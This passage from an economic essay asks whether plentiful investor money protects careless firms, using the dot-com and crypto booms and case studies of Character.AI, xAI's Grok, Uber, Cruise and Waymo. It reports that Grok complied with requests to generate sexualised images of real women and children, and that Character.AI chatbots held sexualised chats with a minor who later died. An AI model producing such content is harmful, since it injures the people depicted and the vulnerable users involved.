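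Abundant capital can also create the poor firms that pose a risk under the rival hypothesis. A startup that raises $200 million in a boom may hire staff and sign computing contracts on the assumption that it can raise $500 million two years later. If the boom ends first, the startup has large bills, little cash and a product that it needs to sell quickly. It may then cut its safety team, even if it tested carefully while money was plentiful.

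## Evidence from the dot-com and crypto booms

The AI funding boom hasn't ended, so nobody can yet compare how developers behave when money is plentiful with how they behave after investors withdraw. Investors pulled out of internet companies in 2000 and 2001, and out of cryptocurrency in 2018 and again in 2022. Those earlier booms offer evidence on whether funding kept careless firms in business, whom the firms harmed, and whether their conduct improved after the funding fell.

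### The logic of "get big fast"

Many internet startups of the late 1990s followed a strategy called "get big fast". They spent heavily to win customers before anyone else did, accepted large losses, and expected to profit once rivals gave up. Their investors rewarded speed, as the fourth premise describes.

The strategy can work for a product with network effects, meaning each new user makes it more useful to the others. An auction site with 1,000 users has about 500,000 possible pairs of buyer and seller, and one with 2,000 users has about 2 million. The larger site attracts the next user more easily, so an early lead tends to grow. But a parent buying a doll from an online toy shop gains little from other parents' purchases.

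In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) argue that investors applied this reasoning to many businesses it didn't fit. They cite research by Bolton and Heath, who found that the business press praised the advantages of being first much more than academic studies did. Managers who followed the press more closely believed in those advantages more strongly.

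In the paper's model, venture investors copy one another. Each can see what the others fund but not the research behind the choice, and results take a long time to arrive. Suppose big and small companies seem equally promising at first, and each investor's own research identifies the better kind two times in three. The first two investors both follow their research and back big companies. A third investor's research favours small ones, but two findings outweigh one, so this investor puts the chance that big companies are the better bet at two in three and copies the others. Everyone who comes later does the same. If small companies are in fact the better bet, the whole market will still back big ones at least one time in nine, because that is how often the first two investors will both be misled.

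This kind of copying can spread a careless practice even if no investor favours carelessness. If the first companies to win funding launched without testing, later investors may take an early launch as a sign of promise.

### eToys and the Christmas of 1999

The online toy retailer eToys followed the strategy openly. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, quotes its chief executive, Toby Lenk, as saying, "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand." At $86 a share, eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than that of the established chain Toys "R" Us. Yet eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, an amount Toys "R" Us brought in in a single day.

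For a time during the dot-com boom, few people expected internet companies to make a profit. Goldfarb and colleagues show that after Christmas 1998 the press judged online shops by their customers and sales and rarely mentioned costs. They also cite studies in which website traffic helped to predict internet companies' share prices, even after accounting for traditional measures. Companies could raise both sales and traffic by spending investors' money, so these figures were weak evidence that a business worked.

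That changed after Christmas 1999. Online sales doubled or trebled, but few companies made money, and they could no longer blame early problems. By November 2000 eToys shares had fallen to $6.25. They later traded at nine cents, and the company closed in March 2001. The NASDAQ, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, fell by 77% between March 2000 and September 2002.

Poor profits ended the dot-com boom. Harm to customers played little part, although some customers did suffer. In July 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that seven online retailers would pay a total of $1.5 million over late deliveries during the 1999 holidays. The seven included Toys "R" Us and Macy's as well as the startup CDnow, so established companies had also promised deliveries they couldn't make on time.

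A more serious case arose after the money ran out. Toysmart, a toy retailer mostly owned by Disney, had promised never to share its customers' personal information. It closed in May 2000 and offered its customer database for sale, including details about children. The FTC sued to stop the sale, and a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the data destroyed. Toysmart had no need to sell the data while it had money, so this case fits the rival hypothesis that firms short of money are more dangerous.

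The online grocer Webvan raised $375 million when it listed its shares in November 1999. It had already agreed to spend about $1 billion on warehouses across the United States, and it closed in July 2001. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, whose founders expected that building a better supply chain would take time and experiments. FreshDirect refined its service from one site in Queens, New York, instead of pursuing fast, unprofitable growth. But FreshDirect began deliveries in 2002, when investors no longer rewarded rapid expansion, so its example doesn't show that a careful grocer could have raised money in 1999.

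### How many dot-coms survived

Goldfarb and colleagues found that internet companies survived about as often as companies in other young industries, although most accounts of the crash describe mass failure. They started with 1,142 funding requests that one venture firm in the north-eastern United States had received. They removed businesses that didn't depend on the internet or never launched a product, and a few with missing data, which left 788 companies. About 48% of these were still offering their service in 2004, independently or under a new owner.

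| Industry | Period | Companies closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2000–2003 | 6–15% |
| Internet | 2004 | 19% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres | 1921 | 30% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |

Counting acquired companies as survivors slightly inflates the survival rate for internet companies, though only 57 were acquired. The sample may also contain more weak startups than the industry as a whole, which would lower the rate.

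The study is a rare test of whether funding keeps firms alive. About 41% of the companies had raised money from private investors, including 14% that had raised it from venture firms. If that money had protected weak companies for long, funded companies should have outlasted the rest. Goldfarb and colleagues found no reliable link between a company's survival and whether it had raised money or how much it had raised.

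This is evidence against the simplest form of the second premise, but the study covers the bust as well as the boom. Investors' money may have postponed some closures from 1999 to 2000, when closures jumped among companies of every age. Venture investors may also have shut some companies that could have continued as modest businesses. And since investors try to pick the strongest startups, the lack of a survival advantage might mean that the get-big-fast strategy offset their initial strength.

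A surviving company could still be a terrible investment. The 138 companies in the sample had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion. Of these, 69 closed, 17 were sold or listed, and 52 kept operating. Investors in the companies that had closed, been sold or listed lost an average of 44.5% a year.

Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that the survivors did well because they had too few competitors. Anyone who believed that the first company would take the whole market had no reason to start a second one. If so, a boom can keep careful firms from being founded, and a study of which firms survive would not include them.

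### Good companies in the crash

Investors cut their funding of internet companies overall, rather than just moving money from bad ones to good ones. New commitments to internet-related venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The number of internet companies listing their shares fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000.

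Goldfarb and colleagues use a model to explain why a correction can become a crash. Venture managers learn that big projects are failing and switch to small ones. Their investors see the failures but can't tell whether the projects were big or small. Investors also know that managers share the profits but not the losses, so they suspect managers of taking too much risk. In the paper's worked example, investors withdraw after four failures, just as the managers have begun to choose well.

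The dot-com crash hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet. *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (Townsend, 2015) studied companies outside information technology, such as biotechnology startups, whose investors also held internet companies. It compared the change in their chances of raising another round with the change for other companies. As a hypothetical example, if the chance fell from 60% to 40% for companies with exposed investors and from 60% to 50% for the rest, the exposure would account for ten percentage points of the fall.

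Townsend found that companies with exposed investors lost significantly more funding. Those companies might have been worse, so Townsend also looked at companies backed by several venture firms. Among the backers of the same company, firms with more internet investments were less likely to join the next round. Since the company's quality was the same for all of them, this is strong evidence that good companies lost funding because of their investors' troubles elsewhere.

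A bust can also favour companies that bring in revenue quickly. Janeway and colleagues describe research by Howell and co-authors, who found that in downturns venture investors concentrate on startups that will soon cover their costs, or save their money for companies they have already invested in. Suppose half of the firms in an AI industry are careless, and more of the careful firms have no revenue because they are still testing products. If a bust closes 40% of the careless firms and 50% of the careful ones, the careless share rises to about 55%.

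How much damage this does depends on how long the bust lasts. Gompers and Lerner, using figures that run to 2001, concluded that a long downturn may eventually leave good companies without funding, but that many of the dire predictions seemed overstated. They also thought venture capital was much less effective during booms because investors overfunded particular industries.

### Which technologies attract speculation

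To learn when bubbles form, researchers also need to study new technologies that didn't produce them. Of the 58 technologies that Goldfarb and Kirsch studied, radio had a clear boom and bust, and television and the telephone had milder ones. Insulin, polyester and the laser had none, even though insulin saved the lives of many children.

Goldfarb and Kirsch think a bubble needs uncertainty, a persuasive story, inexperienced investors and "pure plays", which are companies whose fortunes depend on the new technology and whose shares people can buy. Electric lighting shows why access to shares matters. In Cleveland, where Charles Brush demonstrated his arc lamps in 1879, wealthy local investors funded the new companies and mostly kept their shares. In London, small investors could buy shares in companies using the same lamps and had two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9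 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and a crash followed in May. Goldfarb and Kirsch blame the crash, along with lobbying by gas companies, for a law that delayed electric lighting in Britain. The delay left London's streets dark into the 1890s, which also affected people who had never bought shares.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found bubbles after 73% of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It counted as a bubble any rapid rise and fall in the share prices of the companies behind an innovation, whereas Goldfarb and Kirsch use the term only if investors were inexperienced or had foolish reasons for buying. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those with potential for certain network effects. Companies typically sold new shares during the bubbles, so the high prices brought money into the businesses.

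### Token sales

Cryptocurrency let almost anyone invest in pure plays. In 2017 and 2018, startups raised billions of dollars in initial coin offerings by selling tokens, digital units that people can trade and may later use to pay for a service. Most of these startups sold their tokens before the service existed.

A startup selling tokens usually received its money up front rather than in stages. Block.one raised about $4.1 billion between June 2017 and June 2018 for a project called EOS, on terms stating that the tokens carried no rights. Buyers who disliked how the company spent the money could sell their tokens but couldn't withhold the next payment. In 2019 the SEC fined Block.one $24 million, about 0.6% of what it had raised, for failing to register the sale.

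Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, studied more than 1,500 token sales that raised a total of $12.9 billion. Startups were more likely to survive and hire staff if they had disclosed more about themselves, committed credibly to the project and shown other signs of quality. So even in this lightly regulated market, serious projects seem to have fared somewhat better than poor ones, though the startups that grew didn't necessarily protect their customers.

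### Whether investors rewarded safer code

Token projects often run on software that anyone can inspect, and a fault may let a thief take customers' money within minutes. Many projects therefore pay outside specialists to audit their code before release, much as an AI developer might pay for outside safety tests. If investors reward such care even in a boom, abundant capital doesn't necessarily give careless projects an advantage.

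*Initial coin offerings (ICOs) to finance new ventures* (Fisch, 2019) found that, in a sample of 423 ICOs, projects with high-quality code or detailed technical documents tended to raise more money. Projects with patents did not. Better programmers may also have had better ideas or contacts, so the study doesn't show that the code itself attracted the money. Still, it offers some evidence that buyers rewarded careful work they could see.

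Token buyers seem to have cared less about protection from the founders. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared startups' promises with their code for the 50 token sales that raised the most in 2017. Many startups hadn't promised to stop insiders from enriching themselves, and fewer had written such limits into their code than had promised them. A significant number hadn't told buyers that they had kept the power to change the rules. All 50 sales still raised large sums.

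An audit doesn't guarantee safety. Several firms had reviewed the code of the lending service Euler, and one of them missed the flaw that later let a thief take $197 million in March 2023. The thief returned most of the money. Other thefts don't involve faulty code. In March 2022 hackers stole the secret keys that controlled the Ronin network and took more than $600 million from it.

Thieves prefer projects that hold more money, and those projects can also afford more audits, so a fair test of audits would compare thefts from audited and unaudited projects that held similar sums. To test whether audits helped projects raise money, researchers would need to know whether each audit came before or after investors committed. Without such tests, the evidence that projects were rewarded for good code is stronger than the evidence that they were rewarded for audits.

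### Terra and FTX

During the crypto boom of 2021–22, added money clearly hid a warning sign. Anchor, a lending service, paid depositors almost 20% a year on TerraUSD, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Its borrowers paid far too little to cover that. In February 2022, as Anchor's reserves ran low, a foundation supporting the token added about $450 million to them. Depositors kept receiving their interest, and more people joined. In May TerraUSD lost its link to the dollar, and within days it and its sister token Luna had lost about $40 billion in value. The rescue delayed the failure by about three months and made it larger, as we would expect from the second and third premises.

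FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, raised nearly $2 billion from investors including Sequoia Capital, Paradigm, SoftBank, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. In January 2022, its investors valued it at $32 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which secretly took FTX customers' deposits and spent or lost much of the money.

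Some investors had investigated FTX before investing. Temasek, which invested $275 million, said it had spent about eight months on due diligence, reviewed audited accounts, and concentrated on regulation and cybersecurity. It didn't discover that FTX's software let Alameda withdraw money it didn't have. Matt Huang of Paradigm, which invested $278 million, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that FTX had no proper board and that Bankman-Fried hadn't wanted investors on one. Paradigm invested anyway, which fits the evidence that investors accept less control when they compete for deals.

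Customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, after the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak finances. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive and had earlier run the energy company Enron after its collapse, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He reported that FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts, that staff had used a shared email account to access the keys to customers' assets, and that managers had approved payments with emojis in an online chat.

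FTX and Alameda kept going mainly on customers' deposits, used without customers' knowledge, rather than on investors' money. The judge who sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried put customers' losses at $8 billion and investors' at $1.7 billion. AI developers don't hold customer deposits that they could use in this way.

The timing supports both hypotheses about money. Alameda had its special privileges from 2019, and they went unnoticed while investors were eager to buy into FTX. When lenders demanded repayment in June 2022, Alameda repaid them with customers' money, according to Caroline Ellison, who ran the firm. Loose supervision during the boom made the misuse possible, and the shortage of money afterwards made it worse.

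### Conduct after the crypto crash

If plentiful money encourages carelessness, cryptocurrency thefts should fall when the money leaves. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $3.7 billion stolen in 2022 and $1.7 billion in 2023, although the number of thefts rose slightly, from 219 to 231. Chainalysis attributed the smaller losses partly to better security, but there was also less money to steal from the projects that thieves had favoured. The amount stolen rose to $2.2 billion in 2024, when token prices recovered. Because these totals reflect prices as well as conduct, they are weak evidence that the crash made firms more careful.

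The crash also hurt firms that hadn't misused deposits. Coinbase, a listed American exchange, continued to let customers withdraw their money, but its shares fell by about 86% in 2022, and it laid off almost a fifth of its staff that June. Coinbase survived and FTX didn't, so selection did eventually work, but an equally careful smaller exchange might have closed.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

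Observers can misjudge a boom while it is happening. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a Maryland Today interview about their book, Goldfarb said a bubble was forming in machine learning. He gave driverless cars as an example, citing doubts from the head of Waymo about whether they would ever work in all conditions. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The technology worked well enough to sell, though investors may still have paid too much for it.

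The two booms also differ from AI in who gets hurt. Most dot-com losses fell on investors and employees, and most crypto losses fell on investors and customers. There were exceptions, such as the Ronin theft, which US officials blamed on North Korean hackers. United Nations investigators have reported that such thefts help pay for the country's weapons. But the typical victim had chosen to put money in and had a strong reason to check where it went.

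FTX's investors and customers missed the danger even though their own money was at stake. AI investors have even less reason to look for harm to people who never used the system, because those people can't withdraw money or refuse to invest. The booms therefore make it more plausible that AI investors will overlook careless treatment of outsiders, but they don't show how often that happens.

Money from a speculative boom can also fund careful work. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a young company that put unusual emphasis on safety. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers.

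Both booms ended when people saw figures they could check, such as the profits from Christmas 1999 and Alameda's accounts. An AI developer's accounts can also show that its business is failing, but they are much less likely to show that it has neglected the risk of a rare disaster. If poor profits started a bust, which developers closed would depend on their cash and revenue, whether or not they had been careful.

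## What happened to AI ventures after safety failures

The histories of individual companies can show what happens after a product hurts someone, which industry totals can't. Enough evidence with known dates exists to compare five companies: the chatbot company Character.AI, Elon Musk's xAI, and the driverless-car developers Uber, Cruise and Waymo. For each one, it helps to know how much money it had, when the harm happened and became public, how long it took to change its conduct or close, who forced the change, and what it would plausibly have done with less money.

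The order of events can help distinguish between the competing explanations. If surplus money protects careless companies, investors should keep funding them after the harm becomes known, and the companies should change their conduct only when the funding stops. If a shortage of money causes carelessness, conduct should get worse as the cash runs out. If courts and regulators matter most, conduct should change soon after they act, regardless of how much cash the company has.

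### Character.AI's growth and the first lawsuit

Character.AI's chatbots play real or fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built there. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began one of many lawsuits against the company, quotes Shazeer explaining that for a large company it was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", whereas a startup could "just move faster". This is close to Shavell's argument that people with less to lose take less care, since Google held its chatbot back and had far more money than any startup.

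Kentucky alleges that the founders put rapid growth ahead of children's safety. If so, they were rushing before the company raised most of its money. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the app opened in September 2022 and that the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023. The prospect of such a round may still have encouraged them to rush.

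Investors' money then let the app grow at a heavy loss. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), so the whole $150 million would have paid for about 11 months. Subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million in January 2024, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

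In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after having sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In August, Google rehired the company's founders and licensed its technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Setzer's mother sued in October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the deal came before the lawsuit, it doesn't show that Google knew about the death and paid anyway.

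Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, accepts that Character.AI's safety problems began before the deal but argues that losing its founders and several of its best staff in the deal can't have helped the company deal with them. TBPN Digest (2025), a secondhand and therefore weak source, says the company had about $100 million in cash afterwards. It also says Character.AI had removed romantic chatbots from its homepage before the deal and was recommending sexualised ones again by October. If that is right, spare cash didn't make the company more careful.

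### How Character.AI changed its conduct

On the day Setzer's family filed the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company had probably prepared the measures beforehand, but it hadn't introduced them in the eight months since his death.

Character.AI made a much larger change a year later. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company gave regulators' questions as one reason. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children, and two families in Texas had also sued. The ban came 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after the first lawsuit.

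Character.AI expected to lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the ban, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). But Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that children could still get in by entering a false birth date, so the announcement is better evidence of what the company felt it had to promise than of how well it protected children.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits that same month. The filings contained no admission of liability and did not list settlement amounts (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The families' lawyers had argued that Google was also responsible because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google. Plaintiffs can get around the judgment-proof problem by suing a partner rich enough to pay damages.

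### Two readings of the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In August it had revenue of $5.3 million and an operating loss of $8–9 million, according to Rijo, so customers and advertisers covered less than 40% of its costs. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

One reading is that capital delayed selection. The company never came close to supporting itself, so without investors it would have closed years earlier or stayed small, and fewer children would have used it. The bankruptcy filings support this reading. Koebler reports that the company said in them that its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

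But this delay had little to do with safety. Investors were covering the cost of computing, and they would have done the same for a careful chatbot company with the same prospects. There is also little sign that they paid to keep Character.AI going after the lawsuits began. The company seems to have relied on money it already had, which makes this more a case of financial slack than of a soft budget constraint.

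The other reading is that selection worked through the courts. Lawsuits and regulators scared off investors, according to Rijo, and the company then ran out of money. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Many staff also left because they doubted the company would last, and in September 2026 its chief executive went to Disney, taking much of the technical team with him.

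But no court had found the company liable, and high costs might have ended it anyway. To separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the costs, we would need to know whether investors would have funded the same losses at a company with no lawsuits. They have funded much larger losses at OpenAI, which also faces lawsuits over users' deaths, so lawsuits alone don't drive investors away. Lawsuits probably matter most when a company's prospects are already poor.

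Selection through the courts explains the changes in conduct better than the supply of capital does, because both sets of restrictions followed legal pressure, not a shortage of cash. Capital is the better explanation for the scale of the harm, since investors funded an app that millions of people used but that couldn't cover its costs.

### What survived the bankruptcy

Market selection also eliminated less of the company than the bankruptcy suggests. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million. That is about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation. Only $24.7 million of the bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for another $20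 million. A court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

The buyer plans to keep the app running, so the product may outlast the company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the accounts of users under 18 won't pass to the new owner. State attorneys general had pressed for such protection. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they counted 2.1 million minors' accounts and that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted.

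The people who made the early decisions lost little. Google's payment reportedly gave early investors about two and a half times the 2023 valuation. Shazeer became a leader of Google's Gemini models and moved to OpenAI in 2026. Those who stayed, including creditors and staff with shares, bore most of the financial loss. A founder deciding whether to launch an untested chatbot might reasonably give more weight to the $2.7 billion than to the $32 million.

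With less money, the app would probably have been smaller and had fewer children using it, but it might not have been safer. As money ran short, the company moved to cheaper models and added advertisements, new filters and age checks. 404 Media attributes the changes to both poor economics and tighter regulation. Regulation could explain the filters and age checks, and the shortage of money could explain the advertisements.

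### xAI and the Grok images

xAI had far more money than Character.AI. It also spent far more, using $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking its Grok chatbot to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

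The table sets the funding beside the response.

| Date in 2026 | Money | Conduct and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | | French ministers report the images to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to act |
| January 6 | xAI announces a $20 billion funding round | |
| January 9 | | X limits Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
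| January 12 | | The UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | | California opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| January 16 | Tesla agrees to invest about $2 billion | California orders xAI to stop producing such images |
| January 26 | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February 2 | SpaceX announces that it is buying xAI | |
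| February 3 | | French police search X's offices in Paris |

xAI raised $20 billion during a scandal over images, but most of the investors had probably decided before the images spread, since reports of the round had appeared in November. The scandal didn't stop the deal from closing or from growing past xAI's $15 billion target. The round doesn't show whether new investors would have accepted the same terms a month later.

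The money that clearly arrived afterwards came from Musk's other companies. Tesla, which Musk runs, signed its agreement on the day of California's order. SpaceX, which he controls, valued xAI at $250 billion in their merger, compared with a reported $230 billion in the January round. A price agreed between two companies under one person's control is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the risk. The merger also let xAI draw on revenue from SpaceX's successful rocket and satellite business. If xAI's managers had expected that support all along, it was a soft budget constraint in Kornai's sense.

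Users didn't punish xAI either. Reuters reported that Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to the research firm Apptopia. Other features may explain the increase, and most Grok users were not in the pictures. Some victims went to court. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on January 15.

Regulators got the fastest results. Nolan reported the first restriction on January 9, one week after France and India acted. That restriction left the tool available to anyone who paid. X added the stricter rule only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had begun its investigation. Even with that rule in place, Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January got sexualised images from most of their requests, including when they said the person in the photograph hadn't agreed.

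European lawmakers later made this kind of harm a legal risk for any company by amending the EU's AI Act to ban "nudification" apps. The ban took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

It is unclear whether a poorer xAI would have behaved differently. Blocking these requests costs little, and rivals with comparable funding already refused most of them, so a lack of money can't explain why xAI didn't. Musk's preferences are a better explanation, since he had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. With less money, xAI would have depended more on investors and advertisers from outside Musk's companies, who might have asked for stricter filters. But a company losing hundreds of millions of dollars a month might also have been reluctant to give up a feature that attracted users.

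### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because the harm is physical, usually recorded on video, and easy to trace to one company. All three developers had rich owners.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Uber, later Toyota, Denso and SoftBank | General Motors (GM), with Honda, SoftBank and Microsoft | Alphabet, later joined by outside investors |
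| Event | Car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, March 18, 2018 | Car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco, October 2, 2023 | Cars enter a freeway construction closure, 2026 |
| Operations stop | Same day | After 22 days in California, 24 days nationwide | Freeway rides only, November 2026 |
| Who acted first | Uber | California's motor vehicle department | California |
| Outcome | Uber sells the unit after almost 33 months | GM stops funding its robotaxis after 14 months | Still running on city streets |

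The Uber car's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never identified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber hadn't designed the system to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had cut the human operators in each car from two to one. The operator that night was watching a television programme on her phone. Five days before the crash, a manager had warned colleagues by email that the cars in Uber's self-driving unit were often in accidents.

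Uber stopped testing at once, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. When Uber's self-driving unit returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and drove at lower speeds. In April 2019 the unit raised $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Investors put in this money after a death, but only once the company had changed its practices, so the case is weak evidence that capital protected careless practices. Uber sold the unit to the driverless-car company Aurora in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut Uber's income and profitable driverless taxis still looked far off.

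A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told regulators about the collision but didn't clearly tell them about the dragging. California suspended the company's permits on October 24. One reason it gave was that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The chief executive resigned in November.

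Cruise agreed to pay fines totalling about $2.1 million to California's utilities regulator, the federal road safety agency and the Justice Department, roughly what it lost every seven hours in 2023. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, cut its budget but kept funding it for more than a year after the scandal. GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

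Waymo's published record is much better. Fortune reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That distance is too short for a firm comparison of fatal crashes, because US drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles and so would have had only about three.

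Waymo has also made mistakes that may not show up in an average. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, and asked the company to keep them off the roads while children were boarding. Waymo refused, but recalled its software the next month. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, one for a problem that did not yet have a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

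### Why the safety records of the car companies differ

Money alone can't explain these differences, because all three companies had plenty of it. Differences in how quickly they needed results may also have mattered. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. Cruise, which GM bought in 2016, was supposed to reach $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025, so it had a reason to expand quickly. Uber's managers feared that a rival with driverless taxis would destroy the company's main business. Alphabet had no such business to protect and could be patient.

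Google and Uber also learned different lessons about human supervision. Around 2013, Google lent partly automated cars to employees and found that they stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. Google then gave up on selling a system that needed a driver to take over and tried to build one that didn't. Uber still relied on a person who might be tired or distracted to catch its software's mistakes, and it removed the second person who might have noticed.

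Waymo differs from Cruise more clearly in its openness with regulators than in its crash rate. In September 2023, just before the accident, Cruise published figures showing 65% fewer collisions than human drivers. Those figures may have been accurate, but Cruise still had a failure that began with how its car responded to a crash and got worse because of how the company dealt with regulators. Waymo's published data deserve some of the same caution, although they cover many more miles.

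These companies worked under different rules from chatbot companies. California could halt Cruise within weeks by withdrawing a permit, without first proving in court that Cruise owed damages. Character.AI had no permit for a regulator to withdraw, and 13 months passed between the first lawsuit and the ban on open-ended chats for minors. Grok's restrictions came quickly, but only after governments had blocked it or threatened to. In these cases, how quickly companies changed their products depended more on whether somebody could stop the product than on how much money the company had.

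### The limits of case evidence

Famous failures are an unrepresentative sample of all failures. Suppose there are 100 well-funded AI companies and 100 poorly funded ones, and ten in each group seriously hurt someone. If reporters and lawyers uncover eight of the ten cases at well-funded companies but only two at poorly funded ones, the well-funded companies will look four times as dangerous even though the true rates are equal. A bias in this direction is likely here, as it was in the research on startup fraud. The companies in this comparison, such as OpenAI after its July 2026 break-in, are known partly because they raised so much money.

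Careful companies are missing from these cases for a similar reason. A developer that delays a chatbot, finds a fault and fixes it leaves no lawsuit to study, however well funded it is. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of funding from the effects of the owner's character, the product, the year and the law, which all differed between cases.

Replika, another companion chatbot company, is a rough comparison because it had raised far less than Character.AI. TBPN Digest reports that a Replika chatbot encouraged a 19-year-old who threatened to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to minors, and Replika removed erotic role-play. It restored the feature for existing users the next month after many of them complained. A companion chatbot can evidently cause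 serious concern without a billion-dollar valuation, and its customers may demand a feature that worries regulators.

No one has observed the same company with less money and everything else unchanged. Character.AI was short of cash in 2026, but by then it had also lost its founders, settled with bereaved families and barred minors from open-ended chats, so comparing it with the company of 2023 doesn't isolate the effect of funding. Comparing Cruise before and after GM's budget cuts doesn't isolate it either, because after the cuts Cruise was no longer running a driverless taxi service whose safety anyone could measure.
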